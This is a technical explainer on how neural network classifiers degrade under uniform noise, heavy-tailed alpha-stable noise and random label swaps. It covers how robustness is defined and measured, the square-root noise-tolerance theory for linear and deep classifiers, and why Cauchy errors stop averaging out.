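# Neural network robustness to uniform noise, heavy-tailed noise and random label swaps: how degradation is measured and what counts as robust

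## What is corrupted, when, and what does a robustness score report?

A neural network classifier is a program that sorts inputs, such as photographs or rows of medical measurements, into a fixed list of classes. Its answers depend on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers set the weights with a training set, a collection of inputs that each have a label giving the right class. They run the inputs through the network and adjust the weights until most answers match the labels. They then try the network on a test set of labelled examples that were not used in training. Accuracy is the share of test examples that the network classifies correctly, and clean accuracy is its accuracy on unaltered test examples. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) reports a clean error of 23.9%, and so a clean accuracy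 of 76.1%, for ResNet-50, a widely used image network, on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes.

A robustness score means little unless the reader knows which data the experimenters corrupted and at what stage, because both "noise" and "robustness" have broad meanings. *On the intrinsic robustness to noise of some leading classifiers* (2020) treats noise as anything that obscures the link between an example's measured features and its class, which includes both grain in a low-light photograph and a labeller's mistake. Much of the literature uses "robust to noise" just as broadly. Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues (2022) surveyed 380 papers in *A.I. Robustness* and concluded that robustness is ill-defined. In *A scoping review of robustness concepts for machine learning in healthcare*, Balendran, Beji and colleagues (2025) found eight concepts of robustness across 274 studies,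 and they list input noise, wrong labels and deliberate attacks as three separate ones.

### Corruption models in small numbers

A corruption model is a specified random rule for altering inputs or labels. Its distribution sets how likely each error is, and its severity sets how strong the errors are. Degradation is the drop in the network's accuracy between clean and corrupted conditions.

Uniform noise adds to each input value an error drawn evenly from a fixed interval centered on zero, so no error can exceed the interval's half-width. Heavy-tailed noise adds mostly modest errors and occasionally an enormous one. The Cauchy distribution, a member of the alpha-stable family, is the standard example. Random label swaps leave the inputs unchanged and replace a fraction η of the training labels with wrong ones.

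The table gives the results of adding uniform noise, Cauchy noise and, for comparison, Gaussian noise (the bell curve) to a grey pixel with the value 0.5, where 0 is black and 1 is white. Each type of noise has its spread parameter set to 0.1.

| Noise added to 0.5 | Middle half of the results | Middle 95% of the results | Share of results outside 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, half-width 0.1 | 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.41 to 0.59 | none |
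| Gaussian, standard deviation 0.1 | 0.43 to 0.57 | 0.30 to 0.70 | about 1 in 1.7 million |
| Cauchy, dispersion 0.1 | 0.40 to 0.60 | −0.77 to 1.77 | about 1 in 8 |

The three kinds of noise look much alike for half of all draws but differ in the tails. If the experimenter clips the results back into the permitted range, the noise in the Cauchy row turns roughly a hundred pixels of a plain grey 28-by-28-pixel image pure black or pure white, while the noise in the uniform row turns none.

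Label swaps change the training labels but leave the inputs as they were. Suppose a training set has five images of cats and five of dogs, and someone relabels one cat as a dog and one dog as a cat. The swap rate η is then 0.2. A network that identifies all ten animals correctly scores only 8 out of 10 against the given labels, and it could score 10 only by getting two animals wrong.

### Three experiments that share a name

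In the simplest experiment, researchers train a network on clean data, freeze its weights, and then add noise to the test inputs. This simulates a sound network receiving inputs from a poor sensor. Hendrycks and Dietterich designed the ImageNet-C benchmark this way. They applied 15 types of corruption, each at five severities, to ImageNet's validation images, and they ask researchers not to train on the corrupted images.

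The meaning of a drop in score depends on how severe the noise is. Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, added increasingly strong Gaussian noise to the test inputs of five small networks and measured squared error. They describe a common pattern in which error grows slowly at first, then steeply, then levels off once the noise dominates the predictions. A sharp drop in accuracy under faint noise points to a defect in the network, because the input still contains the evidence for the right class. Near the plateau, the noise may have destroyed that evidence, in which case no classifier could do much better. Accuracy measured only at one high noise level cannot show whether the network is defective or the evidence is gone.

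Researchers add noise to training inputs for two different reasons. One is to imitate poor data collection, as KEEL's public repository of test problems does in its *Attribute Noise data sets*. For each input attribute, it replaces the value in 5, 10, 15 or 20% of the examples with one drawn uniformly between that attribute's minimum and maximum. The repository offers versions with noise in the training data only, the test data only, or both. When the training data is noisy and the test set is clean, the drop in score shows how much the bad measurements have harmed learning.

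The other reason to add noise is to teach the network to classify noisy data. Adding it to the training inputs for this purpose is called noise augmentation, and *Robustness Enhancement in Neural Networks with Alpha-Stable Training Noise* (2023) does so with heavy-tailed noise. Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019) justify the method in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*. If the aim is a low average loss over random perturbations, then ordinary training on randomly perturbed inputs pursues exactly that aim, and they found that a single random draw per example is often enough. When noise is used this way, a lower score on clean test data is an accepted drawback, while a low score on noisy test data means that the training has failed or that the test noise differs too much from the training noise.

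The last experiment swaps training labels and keeps the test set clean, which simulates faulty annotation. *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data* (Brodley and Friedl, 2011; first published in 1999) lists subjective judgement, data-entry mistakes and too little information to determine the right label as causes of such errors. Balendran and colleagues add a medical case, in which a recorded treatment is used in place of a diagnosis. Here, a falling score means that the network has learned false associations between inputs and classes.

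The test labels have to stay correct for this to work, so KEEL adds label noise only to the training partitions. Brodley and Friedl warn that if the same faulty process labelled both the training and test sets, a high test score may simply show that the classifier has fitted the systematic errors well.

*Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017) reports that an 18-layer residual network still reached 70% accuracy when trained with five randomly labelled examples for every correctly labelled one. A reader could easily mistake this for evidence that the network also handles grainy test images. The experiment didn't test that, because it corrupted the labels but not the inputs.

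Whether cleaning the training data helps can also depend on what is corrupted. Brodley and Friedl cite work on this by Quinlan from 1986, long before modern networks. As the noise level rises, removing noise from the training inputs lowers accuracy if the data to be classified have the same noise, but cleaning wrong labels raises accuracy. This makes sense because a classifier may well have to classify noisy inputs in use, so training on them helps, but it should not reproduce wrong labels. A method that handles noise well in one experiment may therefore be useless or harmful in another.

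### Average case and worst case

Once the set-up is fixed, one still has to choose which perturbations count. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as an average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\left[\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(c(x))=y\big)\right]$$

Here *f* is the network, *x* is an input with true label *y* drawn from the data distribution *D*, and *c* is a corruption drawn from a collection *C*. The inner probability is the network's accuracy under one corruption. The outer expectation averages that accuracy over *C*, with weights meant to approximate how often each corruption occurs in the world. In practice a benchmark's designers choose the list of corruptions, and if they add gentler ones, the average rises even though the network is the same.

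For contrast they give a common formulation of worst-case, or adversarial, robustness:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p<b}\ \mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(x+\delta)=y\big)$$

The perturbation *δ* is no longer a random draw. An attacker searches for it, subject to a size limit *b* in some p-norm (for p = ∞, the size is the largest change to any single input value). Read literally, this formula has a peculiarity. The minimum stands outside the probability, so the attacker must find one perturbation and apply it to every input. Wang and colleagues place the search inside the average, so that each input gets its own worst perturbation. Expressed as accuracy, their version is

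$$\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(x+\delta)=y\ \text{ for every }\delta\text{ in the permitted set}\big)$$

A robustness score depends heavily on whether the perturbation is drawn at random, chosen once for all inputs, or chosen separately for each input. Imagine ten images and ten equally likely perturbations, each of which spoils a different image. Average-case accuracy is 90%. If one perturbation must be shared by all the images, worst-case accuracy is also 90%, since any choice spoils only one image. If an attacker can choose a perturbation for each image, accuracy is zero. Worst-case robustness usually means this per-input version, and random noise is a far milder test. For linear classifiers with randomly chosen weights and *d* input values, *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (2018) puts the tolerable random noise at roughly √d times the distance to the decision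 boundary, the surface where the classifier's answer changes.

Neither definition can replace the other. Wang and colleagues imagine a network that diagnoses disease from scans, where differences in equipment between hospitals introduce random noise. Training against the worst case might make the network immune to every permitted perturbation on 80% of the scans but leave it often wrong under ordinary noise on the other 20%. They would prefer a network that withstands 95% of random perturbations overall, even if it is immune on far fewer scans. That seems right for sensor noise, because no one chooses the noise to cause an error. But the 95% figure omits a difference that matters to patients, because it could describe a network that fails on every scan one time in twenty or one that fails every time on one scan in twenty.

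### Correct, or merely consistent

Both definitions so far compare the network's answer with the true label. A second family of measures compares it with the network's own answer on the clean input. Hendrycks and Dietterich call this perturbation robustness and define it as the probability, over small perturbations *ε*, that *f(ε(x)) = f(x)*.

Suppose a network classifies 80 of 100 clean test images correctly. Under noise, 70 of those 80 stay correct and 10 become wrong. Of the 20 it originally misclassified, 15 keep the same wrong answer, 3 change to another wrong answer and 2 become correct by chance. Accuracy under noise is 72%, a degradation of 8 percentage points. Consistency is 85%, because it counts the 15 unchanged wrong answers as well as the 70 unchanged correct ones.

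Wang and colleagues point out that a trivial network which always gives the same incorrect answer satisfies a consistency test. On ImageNet, a network that labeled every photograph "toucan" would be perfectly consistent but right only about once in a thousand times. Corrupting the images would not lower its accuracy either, which is a good reason to ask for the clean accuracy alongside any figure for the loss.

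*Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (2018) distinguishes three definitions of an error under perturbation. "Prediction change" compares the new answer with the old one, "corrupted instance" compares it with the true class of the original input, and "error region" compares it with the true class of the altered input. Error region is the most faithful definition when noise is strong enough to change what a picture shows, but it can seldom be measured because nobody has labelled the altered pictures. All three definitions agree if the network classified the original input correctly and the perturbation doesn't change the true class. The disagreements that matter in practice come from inputs that the network misclassified before the perturbation.

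The size of this problem varies with the model. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) reports both kinds of score for language models acting as judges, under a perturbation of position. GPT-4o-mini gave the same verdict both times on 80.9% of items but was correct both times on only 61.0%, so its verdict was stable but wrong on about a fifth of items. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the two figures were 96.9% and 95.3%. This perturbation is not random noise, but the same arithmetic applies to noise, and the weaker the model, the more a consistency score can overstate its performance.

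The same happens with image classifiers. In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) scored networks on whether their answers and confidence held steady under six mild changes, including Gaussian noise. On a retinal imaging task, the average consistency score was far above accuracy, so many wrong predictions were stable. This was partly because the training and test data had different mixes of classes, and correcting for that closed about 40% of the gap. In every model family, consistency was also worse than the network's ordinary confidence at identifying wrong answers on clean images.

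Consistency is still useful because an operator can monitor it on live data without labels, and because erratic answers are themselves a fault. But it cannot replace accuracy under noise, since a paper that reports only "stability" doesn't show whether the stable answers are right.

| Set-up | Corrupted data | Stage | Measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise on test inputs, scored for correctness | Test inputs | After training, weights fixed | Share of answers on noisy inputs that match the true label |
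| Noise on test inputs, scored for consistency | Test inputs | After training, weights fixed | Share of answers that match the network's own clean answer |
| Noise on training inputs, as poor data | Training inputs | Before training | Accuracy on clean test inputs, or on equally noisy ones |
| Noise augmentation, as treatment | Training inputs | During training | Accuracy on noisy test inputs, with clean accuracy as the price |
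| Label swaps | Training labels | Before training | Accuracy on a test set with correct labels |
| Adversarial perturbation, for comparison | Test inputs, altered by search | After training, weights fixed | Share of inputs classified correctly under every permitted perturbation |

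## How much uniform random noise can a classifier tolerate?

A classifier can typically tolerate random noise about √*d* times as large as the input's distance to the decision boundary, because independent errors in the *d* input values mostly cancel out. Some classifiers, though, tolerate noise only about as large as that distance, and the proof assumes conditions that real networks meet only approximately.

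### Noise from a ball

The size of a perturbation *δ* with *d* values is its p-norm:

$$\|\delta\|_p=\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{d}|\delta_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

The p-norm of a perturbation is the sum of the absolute values of its entries for p = 1, its ordinary length for p = 2, and its largest absolute entry for p = ∞. All perturbations with a p-norm of at most *r* form a ball of radius *r*. Uniform Lp noise is a random point in that ball, with regions of equal volume equally likely to contain it.

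The choice of p determines how evenly the error spreads over the pixels. With p = ∞ the ball is a cube, which gives independent uniform noise of half-width *r* on every pixel. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, use this noise to model rounding. An 8-bit camera rounds each pixel to one of 256 levels, which are 1/255 apart on a scale from 0 to 1. The rounding error is therefore at most about 0.002 in either direction.

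They describe p = 1 as sparse noise and use it to represent salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white. But noise from an L1 ball is not strictly sparse, because it changes every pixel, though less evenly than noise with a larger p. Over 3,072 values, the largest change is typically about 8.5 times the average, compared with 4.5 times for p = 2 and 2 times for p = ∞. *Investigating the Corruption Robustness of Image Classifiers with Random p-norm Corruptions* (Siedel, Shao and colleagues, 2023) treats salt-and-pepper noise separately, by setting a chosen share of the values to 0 or 1.

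How much noise a radius *r* adds to each pixel value depends on p and *d*. The standard deviation is about *r*/√*d* for p = 2 and about 1.4*r*/*d* for p = 1, so both shrink as images get larger. For p = ∞ it is *r*/√3 at any image size. The CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 benchmarks contain small colour photographs of 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so *d* = 3,072. An L2 radius of 0.5 then gives each value a standard deviation of about 0.009, or 2.3 of the 255 grey levels. The table applies the same conversion to the largest radii that Siedel and colleagues used in testing on CIFAR images.

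| p | Largest radius | Standard deviation per value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 0.092 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.090 |
| ∞ | 0.15 | 0.087 |

The radii differ by a factor of more than 1,000, but the noise on a typical pixel is almost equally strong in all three cases.

### Drawing the noise

For p = ∞, an ordinary random number generator is enough to sample points uniformly from the ball. For other values of p, the obvious method is to draw points from the surrounding cube and discard those outside the ball. With p = 2, this keeps 79% of the points in two dimensions but fewer than one in 10⁴⁰⁰⁰ in 3,072 dimensions, so no computer would ever draw a point inside the ball this way.

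Barthe, Guédon and colleagues (2005), in *A probabilistic approach to the geometry of the $\ell_p^n$-ball*, proved that a short recipe gives exactly the right distribution:

1. Draw *d* independent values *g₁*, …, *g_d* from the density proportional to $e^{-|t|^p}$. For p = 2 this is a Gaussian, and for p = 1 it is a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and longer tails.
2. Draw one more value *Z* from an exponential distribution with mean 1.
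3. Divide every *gᵢ* by $(\sum|g_i|^p+Z)^{1/p}$ and multiply by the radius *r*.

An equivalent method, which *Large deviations for random matrices in the orthogonal group and Stiefel manifold* (2021) credits to Schechtman and Zinn, divides the vector of *gᵢ* by its p-norm and multiplies it by *r* and by *U*^(1/*d*), where *U* is uniform between 0 and 1. In high dimensions, *U*^(1/*d*) is almost always close to 1, so noise "of size at most *r*" almost always has size close to *r*. With *d* = 3,072, the median of *U*^(1/*d*) is 0.9998, so half of all draws land within 0.03% of the ball's surface.

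### A linear classifier with 3,072 inputs

Take a classifier that multiplies each of the 3,072 values by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and answers according to the sign of the total:

$$f(x)=w^{T}x+b$$

Suppose the weight vector *w* has length 1 and the image's score *f*(*x*) is 0.5. The image then lies 0.5 from the decision boundary, so an attacker who moves it straight towards the boundary needs a perturbation of length 0.5.

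Adding independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 to every value gives a noise vector with a length of about 0.25 × √3,072, or 13.9, nearly 28 times the distance to the boundary. But almost all of that length lies in directions that don't affect the score. The score changes only by the weighted sum of the noise values, whose variance is 0.25² times the sum of the squared weights. The squared weights sum to 1, so the score has a standard deviation of 0.25. The boundary is two standard deviations away, so the label flips with probability 2.3%.

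Uniform noise with a half-width of 0.43 does the same, provided the weights are spread out. Its standard deviation is also 0.25, and a sum of thousands of small independent contributions is close to Gaussian whatever the shape of each one. (Cauchy errors are an exception, because they do not average out in this way.)

"Tolerance" in this example depends on how many flips one will accept:

| Standard deviation per value | Typical length of the noise | Chance that the label flips |
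|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 5.5 | 1 in 3.5 million |
| 0.15 | 8.3 | 0.04% |
| 0.20 | 11.1 | 0.6% |
| 0.25 | 13.9 | 2.3% |
| 0.50 | 27.7 | 16% |
| 1.00 | 55.4 | 31% |

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) runs the calculation backwards, from the error rate under noise to the distance to the boundary. If a linear classifier makes errors at rate *μ* under Gaussian noise of standard deviation *σ*, that distance is −*σ*Φ⁻¹(*μ*), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. An error rate of 1% at *σ* = 0.1 puts the nearest error at a distance of 0.23. In three dimensions the noise has a typical length of 0.17, so an error at that distance is unsurprising. In 3,072 dimensions the typical length is 5.54, so the nearest error is more than 20 times closer to the original image than a typical noisy image is. A classifier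 can therefore appear robust to noise but vulnerable to attack even if its boundary is not unusual.

### The general result for linear classifiers

Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, proved the square-root relation for linear classifiers and noise on an ordinary sphere. Franceschi and colleagues extended it to every p from 1 to infinity. They draw a random *v* from the Lp ball of radius 1, multiply it by a scale *α*, and define the tolerable noise at an image *x* as the smallest scale that changes the label with probability at least *ε*:

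$$r_{p,\varepsilon}(x)=\min_{\alpha}\big\{|\alpha| : \mathbb{P}\big(g(x+\alpha v)\neq g(x)\big)\ge\varepsilon\big\}$$

Here *g*(*x*) is the classifier's answer. This is a measure of consistency, not of accuracy.

Their Theorem 1 compares this quantity with the smallest perturbation that an attacker needs, *r*\*ₚ(*x*), measured in the same norm. For a two-class linear classifier and small enough *ε*,

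$$\zeta_1(\varepsilon)\,d^{1/p}\frac{\|w\|_{p'}}{\|w\|_2}\ \le\ \frac{r_{p,\varepsilon}(x)}{\|r^*_p(x)\|_p}\ \le\ \zeta_2(\varepsilon)\,d^{1/p}\frac{\|w\|_{p'}}{\|w\|_2}$$

where 1/p + 1/p′ = 1, so that p′ = 1 when p = ∞, and p′ = 2 when p = 2. The factors ζ₁ and ζ₂ depend on *ε* but not on the image or its number of pixels. The restriction to small *ε* is unavoidable, because symmetric noise can never flip a two-class linear classifier more than half the time, however strong it is.

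The proof follows the example above. The label flips when the noise moves the score across zero, so the probability of a flip depends on the spread of *wᵀv*. Barthe and colleagues had shown that this spread is of order ‖*w*‖₂/*d*^(1/p). Markov's inequality, which limits how often a positive quantity can far exceed its mean, then implies that the flip probability is below *ε* when the noise is below the lower bound. The Paley–Zygmund inequality implies that the probability is at least *ε* when the noise is above the upper bound. An attacker needs a perturbation of size |*f*(*x*)|/‖*w*‖ₚ′, and dividing the random-noise tolerance by this distance gives the factor in the theorem.

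The bounds are loose but still informative. Franceschi and colleagues give explicit constants for Gaussian noise. With *ε* = 2.3% and a distance of 0.5, these constants put the tolerable length between about 10 and 32, and the exact value in the example was 13.9.

What the theorem adds is the dependence on the weights. The table evaluates *d*^(1/p)‖*w*‖ₚ′/‖*w*‖₂ for *d* = 3,072, leaving out the constants.

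| Noise | Equal weights on all values | Random weights | All weight on one value |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 1 | 55 | about 200 | 3,072 |
| p = 2 | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| p = ∞ | 55 | 44 | 1 |

The square root of 3,072 is about 55. Franceschi and colleagues prove that if the weight vector points in a random direction, the factor divided by √*d* approaches a constant as *d* grows, for every p above 1. The constant is 1 for p = 2 and about 0.8 for p = ∞. For p = 1, there is an additional factor of √(2 ln *d*), which grows slowly.

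The bottom right cell is the exception they point out. If a classifier uses only one pixel, random errors can't cancel out, so with p = ∞ the random error on that pixel has to be about as large as the attacker's. More generally, the factor for p = ∞ depends on how many pixels the classifier really uses, and it is √*k* for a classifier that uses *k* pixels with equal weight.

In the worked example, spreading the weights equally across the pixels makes a classifier slightly less tolerant of random noise and much easier to attack. Its flip rate reaches 2.3% at a half-width of 0.43, compared with about 0.52 for a one-pixel classifier with the same score. Changing every pixel by 0.009 defeats it, whereas the one-pixel classifier withstands any change below 0.5. A high ratio of random to worst-case tolerance can therefore simply mean that the classifier is easy to attack.

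The figure of 55 for a one-pixel classifier under L2 noise arises because the length of the noise includes changes to 3,071 pixels that the classifier ignores.

### From straight boundaries to deep networks

Deep networks can have curved decision boundaries, so Franceschi and colleagues extend the linear result by assuming that the boundary is "locally approximately flat". They consider the plane tangent to the boundary at the point nearest the image, and two planes parallel to it, one slightly nearer the image and one slightly farther away. They assume that, within some radius *η* of the image, the network gives its original classification everywhere on the image's side of the nearer plane and a different one everywhere beyond the farther plane. If each parallel plane is displaced from the tangent plane by a fraction *γ* of the image's distance to the boundary, the theorem's bounds loosen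 only by factors of 1 − *γ* and 1 + *γ*. In these bounds, the boundary's local slope replaces the linear classifier's weights.

The requirement on *η* is the hardest to meet. The slab has to hold out to about the tolerable noise size, because the noise lands much farther away than the closest boundary point and flatness near that point is not enough. For an image 0.5 from the boundary in 3,072 dimensions, that is a length of 14 or more. Franceschi and colleagues allow exceptions, provided that the condition holds for most of the noise.

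The square-root result for nonlinear classifiers comes from Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), *Robustness of classifiers*. They limit the boundary's curvature, which they measure by the largest ball that fits against it on either side. For noise in a single random direction, their sufficient condition requires the ball's radius to be at least 5*d* times the distance to the boundary, or 7,680 times in the running example, and a further constant makes the requirement stricter. They could not estimate this curvature reliably in high dimensions, so they plotted two-dimensional slices of real networks' boundaries. These looked nearly straight except where the regions of three classes meet. The plots are encouraging, but they don't establish that the boundaries meet such a strict condition.

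Fawzi and colleagues' 2016 measurements are better evidence than the slices. In their experiment, an attacker could search for a perturbation only within a randomly chosen subspace of *m* dimensions. The theory predicts that the attacker needs √(*d*/*m*) times the unrestricted distance. Across four image networks, tested on 1,000 images each, the average ratio of measured to predicted size stayed between 1.00 and 1.10, even when *m* was only a hundredth of *d*. For a large photograph, though, a hundredth of *d* is still more than a thousand dimensions. The paper illustrates purely random noise (*m* = 1) but doesn't include it in these averages.

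Franceschi and colleagues first tested random noise on a linear classifier that separates handwritten digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9 with 84% accuracy. For 1,000 test images and a range of p, they searched for the smallest radius at which 1.5% of random perturbations flipped the label. A formula combining √*d*, the attacker's distance and one fitted constant (0.72) closely matched the results. With the same constant, the formula also came close for VGG-19, a deep network that classifies ImageNet photographs, at every p they tried. The VGG-19 test used only 200 images and relied on a search algorithm to estimate the attacker's distance. Such a search can miss a nearer error, in which case the true ratio would be higher than the measured one.

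Ford and colleagues ran an independent check with Gaussian noise. For each test image, they found the noise level that produced a 1% error rate and compared it with the distance to the nearest error an attack could find. Most results for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks were close to the linear prediction. A network trained adversarially, on perturbations found by search, deviated most, and its nearest errors were farther away than predicted.

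Individual images can depart much more from the linear formula. At a standard deviation of 0.08, noise made the classifier label a photograph of a panda a "miniature poodle" in 0.1% of draws. The formula predicts a poodle error at a distance of 0.246, which is tolerably close to the 0.189 found by an attack targeting that class. But the poodle boundary was not the nearest, since an attack that could target any class found a different error at 0.024.

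### Coarser rounding

The theory has a practical use in deciding how coarsely one can store an image. Rounding to steps of size Δ acts roughly like uniform noise with half-width Δ/2. Using their fitted constant, Franceschi and colleagues estimate the largest safe step as

$$\Delta=\frac{2\times0.72}{\sqrt{\pi}}\,\sqrt{d}\,\|r^*_\infty(x)\|_\infty$$

VGG-19 takes images of 224 × 224 pixels in three colours, about 150,000 values, so √*d* is 388. If an attacker could change the network's answer by moving every value by a tenth of a grey level, the formula would allow steps of about 32 grey levels. That leaves eight levels, or 3 bits, per colour value.

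They compared the prediction with the actual number of bits needed for 8,000 ImageNet photographs and found good agreement. Most images kept their label even when heavy rounding, for example to 3 bits, had obviously damaged them. But rounding is not really random. With so few levels, a smooth sky would turn into broad bands in which neighbouring pixels have similar errors. The experiment included dithering, a standard technique that scatters rounding errors to make the picture look better. Dithering probably also made the errors more like the independent noise in the theory, so the result may not apply to plain rounding.

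### Where the argument breaks

Curvature can remove the advantage altogether. If a network gives the right answer only inside a sphere of radius 0.5 around the image, every direction is as bad as the worst one, and any noise longer than 0.5 flips the label. Over 3,072 values, noise of that length has a standard deviation of 0.009 per value, compared with the 0.25 that the flat boundary allowed. Ford and colleagues use the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality to show that, for a boundary of any shape, if 2.3% of noisy images are errors at a standard deviation of 0.25, at least half of the noisy images lie within 0.5 of an error. A flat boundary attains this limit. The guarantee covers only the noisy images, so it does not bound the clean image's distance from an error.

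Correlation between pixels is a more ordinary danger. Suppose the lighting varies, so that every value in the image shifts by the same random amount. With equal positive weights of 1/√3,072, the errors add up instead of cancelling, and the score moves by 55 times the shift. The noise level that gives 2.3% flips falls from 0.25 per value to 0.0045. If half the weights were positive and half negative, the shift would cancel exactly and never change the label. For Gaussian noise with covariance matrix Σ, scaled so that the variances sum to 1, Franceschi and colleagues replace √*d* with

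$$\frac{\|w\|_2}{\|\sqrt{\Sigma}\,w\|_2}$$

This factor is small when the noise is concentrated in the directions that the classifier uses. They tested a related case by adding noise only to nearly white pixels in 30,000 photographs. The tolerance mostly stayed within a factor of two of √*d* times the attacker's distance, as predicted, but it was higher than that in some images with large white areas. They suggest that white pixels often belong to the background, so their positions are not random relative to the features that VGG-19 uses. The prediction underestimated the tolerance in these images, but noise concentrated on the object itself could plausibly make it an overestimate.

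Large noise can move the image beyond the region where the boundary is flat, or hide the object so completely that keeping the old label is no longer desirable. Clipping can also bias the errors. If a pixel is black, clipping removes all the negative errors and keeps the positive ones, so Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.25 brightens the pixel by 0.1 on average. In an all-black image, the score of a classifier with equal positive weights would shift by about 5.5, eleven times the distance to the boundary in the example. The 2.3% figure is based on the assumption that errors average to zero, which may not hold after clipping.

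Even faint noise does some harm, because an image's tolerance is, in theory, proportional to its distance from the boundary, and some images lie very close to it. Siedel and colleagues tested ordinarily trained networks with six kinds of random noise chosen to be barely visible, including L2 noise of radius 0.5. On average, the error of a DenseNet, a common type of image network, rose from 5.4% to about 6.3% on CIFAR-10, from 23.2% to about 26.1% on CIFAR-100, and from 37.4% to about 37.9% on Tiny ImageNet, which has larger images. If the boundary were flat, noise with a standard deviation of 0.009 per value would almost never change the classification of an image 0.5 from the boundary, but it would change that of an image 0.018 away 2.3% of the time. The additional errors must therefore come from images that were already almost on the boundary, or from places where the boundary is not flat,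 but the error rates alone cannot separate these two explanations.

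## What changes when the noise is heavy-tailed?

A classifier that spreads its weights over thousands of input values can withstand a lot of Gaussian or uniform noise, because the errors mostly cancel out. If the tails of the noise are heavy enough, the errors stop cancelling, and spreading the weights makes the classifier more fragile. Clipping the noisy values to a fixed range restores the cancellation. Results for clipped images may therefore not apply to unclipped signals, even when both experiments use Cauchy noise.

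### The alpha-stable family

Noise has heavy tails if the chance of an error larger than *x* falls only as a power of *x*, roughly *x*^(−α). With α = 1, as in Cauchy noise, that chance falls about tenfold when *x* grows tenfold. About 6.3% of Cauchy errors exceed 10 times the dispersion, and 0.64% exceed 100 times. A Gaussian error exceeds 10 standard deviations less than once in 10²² draws.

Most alpha-stable distributions have no simple formula for their density, so statisticians define them by the characteristic function. This is the average of $e^{itX}$ over draws of the error *X*, and it determines the distribution completely. For symmetric alpha-stable noise it is

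$$\varphi(t)=\exp\big(i\delta t-\gamma|t|^{\alpha}\big),\qquad 0<\alpha\le 2$$

Here δ is the centre of the distribution, normally zero for noise, and γ is the dispersion. Setting α = 2 gives a Gaussian with variance 2γ, and α = 1 gives the Cauchy distribution, whose density is γ/(π(γ² + *x*²)) when δ = 0. Setting α = 1.5 gives the Holtsmark distribution, which astrophysicists use.

The units of γ change with α, so γ is awkward to use for comparing members of the family. The scale *c* = γ^(1/α) always has the same units as the input. It equals γ for Cauchy noise and the standard deviation divided by √2 for Gaussian noise.

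For α below 2, the average of |*X*|^p is finite only if *p* is below α. The variance is therefore infinite for every member of the family except the Gaussian, and the mean exists only if α is above 1. When the variance is infinite, the sample variance never settles as the sample grows, because new extreme values keep making it jump upward.

The main argument for alpha-stable distributions is the generalised central limit theorem. Under the ordinary theorem, the sum of many independent errors with finite variance is approximately Gaussian. If the variance is infinite, the sum may still approach a fixed shape after shifting and rescaling, and that shape must be alpha-stable. Noise that adds up many independent disturbances, a few of them very large, could plausibly take this form. But physical disturbances have a maximum size, so their variance is finite and the sum of enough of them is approximately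 Gaussian. An alpha-stable model of a real device is therefore accurate at best up to some large error size.

*Robustness Enhancement in Neural Networks with Alpha-Stable Training Noise* cites earlier work that used alpha-stable distributions to model switching noise on telephone lines and noise in laser gyroscopes and powerline communication. It also lists radar, sonar, electrocardiograms (ECG) and magnetic resonance images as data that often contain impulsive noise. These examples are weaker evidence for alpha-stable noise in particular, because many other distributions also produce occasional bursts.

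### Why averaging stops working

Take again the linear classifier with 3,072 inputs, a weight vector *w* of length 1 and an image 0.5 from the boundary. If every input value gets an independent alpha-stable error *εᵢ*, the characteristic function of the change in the score is the product of the individual ones:

$$\prod_{i=1}^{d}\exp\big(-\gamma|w_i t|^{\alpha}\big)=\exp\Big(-\gamma\sum_{i=1}^{d}|w_i|^{\alpha}\,|t|^{\alpha}\Big)$$

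The change in the score is thus alpha-stable with the same α, and its scale is *c*‖*w*‖_α, where ‖*w*‖_α = (Σ|*wᵢ*|^α)^(1/α). For α = 2, ‖*w*‖_α is the length of *w*, which is 1 however the weights are spread. For Cauchy noise (α = 1), it is the sum of the absolute weights, which is 1 for a classifier that uses a single pixel value and √3,072, or about 55, for one that weights all values equally.

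With Cauchy noise of dispersion γ = 0.01, about 2.5 of the 255 grey levels, the score of the evenly weighted classifier has a Cauchy error of scale 0.55. The label flips when this error carries the score past zero, which has probability

$$\frac12-\frac1\pi\arctan\!\Big(\frac{0.5}{0.554}\Big)\approx 27\%$$

For the one-pixel classifier, the scale *c* stays at 0.01 and the flip probability is 0.6%. At the same scale, other values of α give the following flip rates.

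| α | Spread of the score error, equal weights, relative to one pixel | Flips, equal weights | Flips, one pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (Gaussian) | 1 | practically never | practically never |
| 1.5 | 3.8 | 0.4% | 0.06% |
| 1 (Cauchy) | 55 | 27% | 0.6% |
| 0.5 | 170,000 | 50% | 5% |

A single extreme error causes most of the damage. Among 3,072 Cauchy errors of dispersion 0.01, the largest is typically about 28 in size, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. Multiplied by a weight of 1/55, it moves the score by 0.51, just enough to cross the boundary if the error has the right sign. The largest of 3,072 Gaussian errors with a standard deviation of 0.01 is typically about 0.037 and has no noticeable effect.

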